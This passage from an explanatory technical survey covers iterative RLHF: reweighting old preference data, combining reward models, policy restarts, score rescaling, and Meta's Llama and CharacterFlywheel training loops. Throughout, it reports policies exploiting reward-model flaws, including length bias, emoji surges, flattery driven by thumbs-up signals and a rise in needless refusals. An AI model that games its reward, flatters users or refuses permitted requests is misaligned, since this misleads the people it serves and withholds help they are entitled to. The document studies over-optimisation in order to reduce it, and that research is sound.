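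$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)\,\rho(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\rho$ is the starting model that wrote the responses. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

In the invented task, suppose that 1,000 of the starting model's pairs concern a question that takes 100 words to answer. The starting model gives a short correct answer 99% of the time and a long wrong one 1% of the time, so about 20 of the pairs are mixed, with one answer of each kind. The policy trained at $\beta = 0.5$ gives these answers 40% and 60% of the time. For this policy, each mixed pair gets a weight of $(0.4 \times 0.6)/(0.99 \times 0.01)$, or about 24, so the 20 pairs count as much as 480, which is the number of mixed pairs that 1,000 fresh pairs would contain.

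But the reward model still has only 20 human choices about them. If three of those choices were mistakes, they would count as much as about 70 judgements. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. With a largest weight of 24, keeping the same bound takes about 576 times as much data.

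Reweighting also can't supply a kind of response that is missing from the data. As a language model, the starting model gives every response some probability, which is all the formula requires, but a response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be absent from a few thousand pairs.

To keep the weights under control, the researchers flatten them:

$$w_{\text{flat}}=\left(\frac{\pi\pi}{0.9\,\rho\rho+0.1\,\pi\pi}\right)^{0.001}$$

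Here $\pi\pi$ and $\rho\rho$ stand for the products of probabilities in the earlier formula. They then train in stages. After every 100,000 responses from the policy, they retrain the reward model on the same 278,000 or so pairs with new weights, and the policy continues from where it was. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage, because the reward model should be most accurate near there. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and also compared the policies' responses with reference responses:

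| Task and policy | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is averaged over multiple runs (three). The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and the evaluation, with win rates of 57.0% for standard training and 70.4% for the new method. In a longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. The method also adds fairly little time, with three stages taking 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training on the same number of responses.

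It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-seed test, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of that gain. The flattening also makes the correction very small. The fraction inside the brackets cannot exceed 10, so no pair's weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that the current policy is $e^{60}$ times less likely to write still gets a weight of 0.94.

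The researchers say this exponent roughly averages the probability ratios over the tokens of a response, but for their 106-token chat responses, that would take an exponent of about 0.01. They tested exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.4% without a clear trend. They did not include a reward model retrained without weights as a control. Retraining alone might help, because a new model is unlikely to share every quirk the policy learned to exploit in the old one.

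### One round's reward model or several

Developers can keep old reward models as well as old data. After $k$ rounds there are $k$ reward models, $R_1$ to $R_k$, with parameters $\phi_1$ to $\phi_k$. The simplest choice is to optimise only $R_k$. A developer can also treat the $k$ models as an ensemble and optimise the mean or minimum of their scores, or average their parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

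The mean and the minimum require running all $k$ models on every response. Averaging the weights produces one model, which takes no more compute to run than $R_k$. Weight averaging can work only if the networks have the same structure and their weights haven't moved too far apart, which is one reason to train them all from the same pretrained network.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles whose members were all trained on the same data, but here each member was trained on a different policy's responses. This added variety makes it less likely that all the members overrate the same response. However, the oldest member was not trained on responses from recent policies, and it may still have the flaw that the new judgements corrected.

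In the invented task, averaging the scores of the first-round reward model and the corrected one still ranks the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Averaging their weights gives the same result here because the model is linear. Either method would undo the second round's correction. Taking the minimum of the two scores avoids this, but it can also rule out a good response that the first model scores too low only because the response is unfamiliar.

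With 70-million-parameter reward models, Wolf and colleagues found little difference between these options. The mean and the averaged weights did about as well as the latest reward model alone, and none of them matched pooling the data. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved substantially and approached the pooled result by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues conclude that combining reward models helps more when the models are larger. Even so, pooling produces a single reward model trained on all the data, so no rule is needed to reconcile conflicting scores.

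### Where the policy restarts

The policy can start each round from the starting model, from the end of the previous round, or from somewhere between. For the last of these, Wolf and colleagues use *linear interpolation towards initialisation*:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta_{k-1}$ are the policy's parameters at the end of the previous round and $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ are its parameters at the beginning of that round. Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the previous policy, and $\eta = 0$ always returns to the starting model. With $\eta = 0.5$, the starting model's parameters make up half of the mixture at the start of the second round, a quarter at the third and an eighth at the fourth.

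Continuing from an old policy preserves the effects of old reward models. Suppose that the KL penalty in the second round measures distance from $\pi_1$, the policy that the first round produced. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{\,r_2/\beta}\;\propto\;\rho\,e^{\,(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

If training continues from the first-round policy, every error in $r_1$ stays in the exponent. In the invented task with $\beta = 0.5$, one answer in 55 is then long and wrong, compared with about one in 8,000 when training restarts from the starting model with the corrected reward.

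Actual training can do worse than this ideal, because a policy learns only from the responses it writes. The most heavily optimised policy in that task answers correctly 0.4% of the time. If it writes 16 responses, the chance that any is correct is below 10%, so a corrected reward model will rarely have a correct one to reward.

Wolf and colleagues saw this difficulty in practice. Restarting from the starting model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted each time, with the same way of sampling data, improved in every round. The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had lost too much variety for training to change them. (Elsewhere, the paper states that the final round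 was the best for every method, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

Interpolation led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most strongly didn't recover. It worked much better with the 160-million-parameter reward models. The researchers suggest that with more rounds it might perform as well as restarting, but they didn't test this.

Restarting also has the disadvantage of discarding useful training along with the harmful part. Each new policy has to relearn what the last one did well, and it can improve only as far as one round of optimisation allows. It also first produces text like the starting model's again, so the reward model has to stay accurate on both old and new text. This may partly explain why restarting and pooling worked well together.

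DeepSeekMath and Ackermann and colleagues kept training the same policies from round to round, and the policies kept improving. Their KL coefficients were between 0.04 and 0.1, hundreds of times larger than the 0.0001 used by Wolf and colleagues. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the reward scales and algorithms differ, but these policies had probably drifted much less by the end of each round. Continuing from the last policy therefore seems reasonable if it hasn't over-optimised. If it has, the developer can go back to a snapshot from before the decline, or to the starting model.

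Developers who continue must also decide what to do with the rest of the training state. PPO trains a *value network*, which predicts how much reward the policy will earn, and its predictions are out of date once the reward model changes. Ackermann and colleagues reset this network and the optimiser's running averages at every stage. The resets alone raised the win rate only from 59.6% to 60.0%. They also found that retraining the reward model more often than every 100,000 responses gave worse final results, perhaps because the new value network was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000.

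### What average scores hide

When Wolf and colleagues pooled the data and restarted the policies, the gap between average proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. But two reward models can give the same average score while differing on the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. The researchers therefore compared the whole distributions of scores, using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD).

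They first rescale both reward models' scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they compute

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are random scores from the proxy model, $s$ and $s'$ are random scores from the gold model, and $k$ is a measure of similarity. It is 1 for two equal scores and falls towards zero as they move apart, following the curve $e^{-(u-v)^2/2\ell^2}$ with a chosen width $\ell$. If the two distributions are the same, scores from different models are as similar on average as scores from one model, and the result is zero.

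Suppose the gold model gives half of the responses a rescaled score of 1 and the other half −1, while the proxy model gives 90% of the responses −1/3 and the remaining 10% a score of 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so those summaries would show no difference. With $\ell = 1$, the three averages in the formula are 0.82, 0.57 and 0.55, which makes the squared MMD about 0.28. The difference comes from the shape of the distributions, including the 10% of responses that the proxy scores far above the rest, which a policy in training would move towards.

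Wolf and colleagues measured MMD every 300 training steps, on responses to 2,000 instructions not used in training. It fell at first, as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose as the policy moved further away. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. The later reward models were therefore reliable over a longer distance, but each eventually became unreliable, even when the average scores had drawn closer together.

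MMD can also miss errors, because it compares distributions of scores rather than the scores of individual responses. If the proxy in the example gave 1 to every response that the gold model scored −1, and −1 to the rest, it would rank the responses backwards, but the MMD would be zero. In the experiment, reward models trained only on the latest data had consistently low MMD in the final round, although pooling led to better policies. A rising MMD is a useful warning, but a low one is reassuring only if the proxy and gold models also agree on individual pairs.

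The study has limits that matter more than its choice of measure. Its reward model has 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the gold model, and it uses 1,000 judgements per round, far fewer than large projects collect. Larger reward models already changed the results for ensembles and interpolation. The gold model also both labelled the data and did the final evaluation, so learning to please the judge always counted as progress. The experiment can't show what happens when judges share a bias, and it doesn't test for *alignment collapse*, a proposed failure in which retraining reinforces a reward model's errors. The study's more general lesson is that a policy can become too damaged for a better reward model to repair.

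### Comparing scores between rounds

The average proxy reward at the end of one round can't be compared directly with the average at the end of the next, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. The zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt without making the model fit the judgements any worse.

The spread of the scores can change too. If the labels always agree with the scores, as when each label favors the response a gold model rates higher, scaling up all the scores keeps lowering the loss, so the spread depends on when training stops. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, accordingly treats both the zero point and the scale as arbitrary and compares raw score gaps only within one model. The spread also affects policy training, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving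 $\beta$.

In the invented task, both reward models can score the policies from both rounds:

| Policy | Score from the first reward model | Score from the second reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 3.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| After the second round | 1.5 | 2.2 | nearly 100% |

A developer who logged each policy's score from the reward model it was trained against would see the score fall from 3.0 to 2.2 and might conclude that the second round had failed. Comparing scores within one column avoids the problem of reward models using different scales.

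To put several reward models on one scale, a developer can run them all on the same set of responses and rescale each model's scores to the same mean and spread. The set has to stay the same from round to round, because rescaling each policy's scores using that policy's own responses would make every policy average zero and hide any progress.

Rescaling within each prompt also removes constants that differ between prompts. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing responses when reward models disagree, uses

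$$\tilde R_m(x,y)=\frac{R_m(x,y)-\bar R_m(x)}{s_m(x)}$$

where $\bar R_m(x)$ and $s_m(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward model $m$'s scores for the candidate responses to prompt $x$. Developers should do something similar before taking the mean or minimum of several rounds' reward models. Otherwise the model with the widest spread dominates the mean, and a model whose scores are all low determines the minimum. A drawback is that dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates trivial differences when all the candidates are about equally good.

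Subtracting the score of a reference answer, as Fu and colleagues did when shaping rewards, avoids this side effect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses using "I don't know" as the reference. The spread of scores may still differ between reward models, so a 2-point lead over the reference may not mean the same thing in two rounds.

Some comparisons don't need a common scale. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across a shared dataset, then records only which of two responses each model prefers. Rescaling doesn't change which response a model prefers, so the developer could skip that step.

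Rescaling can't show which reward model is right. In the table, the first model scores the first policy higher and the second model scores the second policy higher, and putting the scores on a common scale wouldn't change that. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which compares several kinds of reward, therefore reports a shared measure of accuracy where it can, alongside rewards rescaled within each system. When no program can check the answers, people can provide a shared measure by comparing the two policies' responses to the same new prompts.

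## What published multi-round projects report

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulations or from experiments with a few rounds. Companies rarely publish details of how they run the loop on commercial models, but Meta has described three such projects: Llama 2, Llama 3 and a chat model for its social apps. The Llama accounts mostly describe what the teams did, while the chat model account also gives results for each version, including one that failed.

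### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes several months of training in which annotators delivered a new batch of comparisons every week. For each comparison, they wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was. The first of the 14 batches contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches make up 45% of the total of about 1.4 million comparisons, so even a reward model trained on every batch gets much of its data from recent policies.

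The team collected new comparisons before each new version of the policy because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text from a policy it hasn't seen. It held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. Each batch contained responses from both the newest policy and the one before it, so the annotators' choices also showed whether the policy had improved.

As the policy improved, its responses became harder to tell apart. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 weeks. On helpfulness pairs, the final helpfulness reward model was right 80.7% of the time when annotators called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. The lower accuracy on newer pairs in the 2022 experiment may have had the same cause.

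Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with human feedback. It trained the early ones with rejection sampling, which trains the policy on its own best-of-$n$ responses, and added PPO only towards the end. The third version was trained only on samples from the second. It was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. If the second version seldom rhymed well, the reward model had few good rhymes to select, even if the first version had rhymed well.

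The team then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. The forgetting happened in the policy, so keeping old comparisons for the reward model would not have been enough to prevent it.

To check for over-optimisation, the team scored its policies with a second reward model, trained on public preference data. The two models' scores did not diverge. The team suggests that the frequent updates may have helped, but it had no run without updates for comparison. Its own reward models seemed to overrate the policy somewhat. They gave it a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as a judge, although GPT-4 still chose the latest version more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons, ChatGPT in 32.5%,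 and neither in the rest.

### What Llama 3 changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds that relied less on reinforcement learning. The reward model chose the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for fine-tuning, and DPO followed. The Llama 3 team also tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute and worked better, especially for following instructions.

In each round, the reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, so an old pair can still be useful for training it. DPO adjusts the policy's own probabilities for the two responses in a pair, which achieves less if the policy no longer generates similar responses.

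The Llama 3 team dropped near-ties, keeping only pairs in which annotators called one response "better" or "significantly better". For Llama 2, Meta had kept the closer pairs and added a margin to the loss to widen the score gap when annotators had a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

Annotators could also edit the response they preferred, and the edited version ranked above both originals. This lets the reward model train on responses better than any the policy generated, which comparisons alone can't provide.

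Early rounds had stylistic problems, including too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The team wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples in the training data. The paper gives no results by round, so it is better evidence of what a large project found practical than of how much each change helped.

### A cycle that runs on user traffic

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed over the next nine months. The goal was to increase engagement, or how much people use the product. Engagement can only be measured after people have used a finished model, so training can't optimise it directly and uses reward models as a substitute.

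Each cycle begins with conversations from users and internal testers. The team filters out private and unsafe material, removes some similar prompts, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compare two responses and choose the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor responses. To keep the reward model from relying on superficial features, the team filters the pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and emoji count.

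The reward models then train on the new and old pairs together. The chat model starts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and is fine-tuned on responses that the reward model picked. It then goes through a small DPO stage, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning, the team first selected prompts on which the policy's average reward was lowest. But longer conversations scored lower whatever the quality of the response, and this rule selected four times too many role-play and romance prompts. This happened because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The team switched to prompts on which the scores of several responses varied most, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change their variance.

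Candidates that pass the offline tests go into a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get either the new version or the current one. The team measures *breadth* and *depth*:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar Y_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i>0}$$

Here $\bar Y_i$ is the share of days on which user $i$ was active, and $S_i$ is the user's total activity over the week, such as the number of messages sent. The *lift* is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the current version's.

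Depth counts only active users, so it can fall when a product attracts more people. If 50 of 100 users send 10 messages each, the depth is 10. If a new version also draws in five people who send two messages each, the depth drops to 510/55, or about 9.3, although nobody has written less.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

The team tested reward models from four dates in 2024 on batches of comparisons from the same dates. In this part of the data, which it calls *static*, annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation. The training data grows by one batch from each row of the table to the next.

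| Latest batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right on 72.5% of the September pairs but only 57.2% of the October pairs, from less than a month later. Adding the October pairs to the training data raised accuracy on them to 72.1% and barely changed accuracy on the September pairs. The last model did at least as well on the September pairs as the first model did. The team credits this to changing its annotation guidelines as little as possible, which kept old and new labels from contradicting each other.

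Accuracy was lower on *interactive* data, where annotators held the conversations themselves. On this data, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3%, about chance, on October's. Retraining raised accuracy on the October batch to 64.4%.

The intermediate batches helped surprisingly little with later ones. Before the December pairs were available for training, adding October's data slightly lowered accuracy on them, and adding November's raised it to only 61.9%. The team concludes that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. Another possibility is that the reward models partly learned features specific to one batch, such as the style of whichever candidate model tended to win that month.

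The team doesn't say whether it held these test pairs out of training. If it trained on them, some of the rise from 57.2% to 72.1% is memorisation. The figures for future batches don't have that problem and are more relevant to training a policy.

### One label for training, several for testing

Low accuracy can also result from disagreement among annotators. To study this, the team had three people label each pair in a sample of user conversations. It trained reward models on different selections of the labels, then tested them on one random label per pair and on the pairs where all three people agreed. These are the results for pointwise models:

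| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None from this sample | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

On single labels, training seems to have achieved almost nothing, whereas on unanimous pairs it added about 4 percentage points. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose that each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single label is then right 70% of the time, but three matching labels are right 93% of the time. If a reward model improves from choosing the better response on 65% of pairs to choosing it on 75%, its measured accuracy rises by only 4 points on single labels, from 56% to 60%. On unanimous pairs it rises by 8.5. (Unanimous pairs are probably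 easier as well, which this calculation ignores.)

Noisy labels did much less harm in training. One randomly chosen label per pair worked as well as unanimous labels, and using all three labels for every pair brought no improvement. A developer with a limited budget might therefore buy several labels per pair for the test set and one per pair for training. The team warns that this may not hold for tasks with right and wrong answers, since engagement is largely a matter of taste.

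### Reward model wins and human wins

Before launch, the team compared each version with the previous one. Annotators chatted with both models and chose between their responses, and the reward model scored responses from both. From version 2 to version 7, the new model won 50.2% to 52.5% of the comparisons judged by humans (51.3% on average), but 53.6% to 57.6% of those judged by the reward model (56.3% on average).

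Over-optimisation could produce such a gap, but so would random human error. The reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new response higher, so it involves no random choices. If annotators pick the better response 70% of the time, a version that is better on 56.3% of prompts will win only about 52.5% of human comparisons. Under that assumption, random error accounts for most of the gap. The reward model may also have overrated the new versions, but it is hard to say by how much without sample sizes.

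The small gains added up to a real but modest improvement over five rounds of optimisation. Chaining the human win rates using the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people would prefer version 7 to version 2 about 56% of the time. Separate comparisons with GPT-4o, in which the win rate rose from 38.5% to 46.2%, imply 58%.

### The failure of version 12

After launch, the team could check reward model win rates against what users did. The appendix to *CharacterFlywheel* lists the results for all eight versions:

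| Version | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
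| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, at 70.7%, but lost to its predecessor on internal traffic, with a win rate of 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval about 0.2% to 5.6%), so the true fall may have been slight. Version 12 also had a 66.8% win rate on user traffic under the pairwise reward model, which apparently made the same error as the pointwise model.

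The team attributes the failure to optimisation pushing the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. But the reward itself may also have been worse. Elsewhere in the paper, the team cites version 12's failure as a reason to stop using *user signal models* directly in reinforcement learning. These models predict how a user will react, for example by giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

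The team had found several flaws in thumbs-up signals. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours wordy answers over useful questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users excessively. If these signals caused the failure, lighter optimisation would have reduced the harm but left the bad incentive in place. The team now uses them only to help rank responses for fine-tuning.

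The paper also describes a surge in emojis around versions 11 and 12, which the team corrected with new annotation guidelines and a different mix of data. The appendix doesn't show this surge. The share of responses with an emoji was 20.2% for version 10, 15.9% for version 11 and 16.7% for version 12, all lower than in the first version. The paper's account of the surge is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong.

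In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and they now clean the prompts as well. Retraining the reward model alone may therefore not fix a flaw that appears during optimisation, if the flaw comes from the prompts.

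### A ceiling on the win rate

After version 12, the team decided that a new version's reward model win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. The team also treats a large difference between user and internal traffic as a warning. Like a limit on KL divergence, the ceiling restricts how far a policy moves in one round. Using a win rate is practical because it doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores.

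The figures provide little support for setting the limit at 65%. Three versions exceeded it on user traffic, and two of them were among the most successful. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2%, and version 14 had the largest breadth lift. The team writes that versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limit, but the appendix lists 68.1% for version 14, so strict enforcement would have blocked that release.

Excluding version 12, breadth lifts generally rose with the win rate on user traffic, as one would expect if the reward model was still a useful guide at 68%. But the win rates aren't fully comparable, because the reward model and the previous version both changed from round to round.

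Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between its win rates on the two kinds of traffic, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the others. But a rule chosen after one failure will fit that failure. Even if win rate were unrelated to engagement, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the version with the highest win rate was the one that failed. Other teams could sensibly compare win rates on different sets of prompts, but they should set their own threshold.

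### How much of the gain came from the loop

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight deployed versions improved both breadth and depth. The appendix shows only six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8 and depth fell with version 12. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 have confidence intervals above zero on both measures. That is still a good record, and because each test used random assignment, the new versions probably caused the measured gains.

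New versions could also include changes other than a better reward model. Version 9 let users request images, and the team attributes the version's entire 1.7% lift in breadth to this feature. Version 10 could also send images without being asked, which the team calls the main driver of that version's 2.1% lift. In a separate test, switching from online DPO to GRPO produced a 1.5% lift.

The team also shows a rising curve of cumulative engagement and acknowledges that model updates don't explain all of the increase. Multiplying the eight breadth lifts gives a total of about 21%, but this assumes the gains measured over one week lasted for months. Some may have come from novelty and worn off.

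A controlled test gives better evidence that fresh data matters. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions' conversations. The copy trained on fresh prompts showed 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. The test isolates the value of new conversations, but it doesn't test the value of new human judgements.

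Some specific repairs are also easy to trace. The reward model had favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. After the team added corrective preference pairs and new training data for the policy, the rate of replies in the wrong language on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. This fix resembles InternLM2's targeted patches. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, as judged by a language model.

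Other measures got worse for long periods. Needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5 and didn't return to the earlier level until version 10. The team describes the process as self-correcting, but it depended on people to track refusals and change the data. The score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. Programming matters little for a social chat product, but the decline, like the lost rhymes in Llama 2, shows that a model can get worse at other tasks while it improves on its main goal.

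### Engagement and the user's benefit

In the loop at Meta, the team optimised for what annotators found engaging and measured success by how much people used the product. People may send more messages because they enjoy a conversation, have to correct a misunderstanding, or find it hard to stop. The engagement measures count all three as success. The team tracked safety violations and refusals separately but reports no measure of whether users were better off after weeks or months with the product.

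According to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), Meta's AI characters faced controversy in 2025 after reports that users were creating overtly sexual ones, amid concern about child safety. Meta has restricted teenagers' access to the characters since January 2026. The article does not link the problem to how Meta trained its reward models, but a week of engagement data would not have revealed it, and conversations with those characters could even have registered as a gain in engagement.

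## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Meta's projects updated the reward model between rounds, after annotators had delivered new judgements. *Co-updating* means changing it while the policy is still training. A policy can learn to exploit a frozen reward model within a few hundred training steps, far sooner than annotators can finish a batch. Christiano and colleagues used co-updating in 2017, with people comparing clips throughout training. Most newer methods update the reward model without new human comparisons, so they need another source of information for each update.

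### Three loops that look alike

Researchers use terms such as "online" and "iterative" for three different procedures. In all three, the policy keeps generating new responses, but the procedures differ in who or what judges them.

| Loop | What changes | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model, fresh responses | The policy | Poor responses that the reward model already scores low | Any error in the reward model |
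| Retrained reward model | The policy and the reward model | Scoring errors that the new labels contradict | Errors that the new labels share |
| Self-judging policy | One network that both writes and judges | Poor responses that the network can recognise as poor | Mistakes that the network makes both as writer and as judge |

### Fresh responses for a fixed reward model

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model once, on public preference data, and used it in place of human judges for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote several responses to every prompt. The reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses with those of a reference model, the length-corrected win rate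 was 10.2% before preference training, 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO, and 31.3% after DPO on fresh responses.

The policy improved even though the reward model never changed. The researchers conjecture that a reward model generalises better than a policy, since judging a response is easier than writing one. Fresh pairs also consist of the policy's own responses, while offline data may include few of the mistakes it makes. But in *CroCo*, a policy that kept writing new responses for a fixed reward model did worse than one trained on pairs labelled once.

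Fresh responses also don't change the goal of training. If developers always measure the KL penalty from the starting model, as Dong and colleagues did, the ideal policy is still $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, and more data only brings the policy closer to it. In the invented question-answering task, the faulty reward model $r = 0.5c + 1.0L$ with $\beta = 1$ leads to 89% correct answers, however many responses the policy writes. If developers instead measure the penalty from the latest policy, the same error is added again in every round, and the share of correct answers falls to 40% after two rounds and 5% after three.

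Length bias is an example of this limit. Among responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with length, yet the trained policy wrote much longer responses than its starting model. Training with UltraRM-13B, a reward model with a correlation of 0.19, made responses 14% longer than that policy's and gave a win rate of only 20.7%. Dong and colleagues write that iteration amplifies length bias. They reduced it by subtracting a penalty for each character from the score. This shortened responses by 42% and raised the length-corrected win rate to 38.1%, but the score on a second benchmark, which has no length correction, fell from 29.1 to 22.1. The researchers noticed the bias and corrected it themselves; further rounds with the same reward model would not have done so.

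### A policy that judges its own responses

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which one network serves as both policy and reward model. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, the network is prompted to grade its own responses, then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Each round of training therefore changes the judge as well as the policy. The method works to the extent that the network can recognise better answers than it usually writes. If the network has learned something false, however, it will both write the falsehood and grade it favourably.

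*Mutual-Taught* includes a comparison with Meta-Rewarding, a successor to this method. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, self-judging and a fixed external reward model gave similar results after one round, but not later:

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (Meta-Rewarding) | 23.1% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
| Fixed external reward model (iterative DPO) | 23.1% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

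The figures are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The researchers who reported them were promoting a rival method, and the external reward model had learned from a lot of preference data. But the self-judging policy was also trained on outside data, since the team started it on judgements written by GPT-4o. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites another self-judging method, URPO, as evidence that self-generated rewards alone often fail to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that human preference data is still necessary.

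One way to limit the damage is to rely on the internal judge for only part of training. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that write themselves short guidance before each decision, and this guidance also serves as a reward. Training phases in the reward as the guidance improves, then reduces it later. The method outperformed GRPO alone in three simulated environments. Training a separate guidance model in advance produced gains that were unstable or did not last.

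### Labels from the order of the policies

Mutual-Taught keeps the policy and the reward model separate and updates them in turn. The team, from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts. In the first step, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt in one part, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the result. In the second step, the old and new policies each answered the prompts in another part. Every pair counted as a victory for the new policy's response, and these labels trained the reward model:

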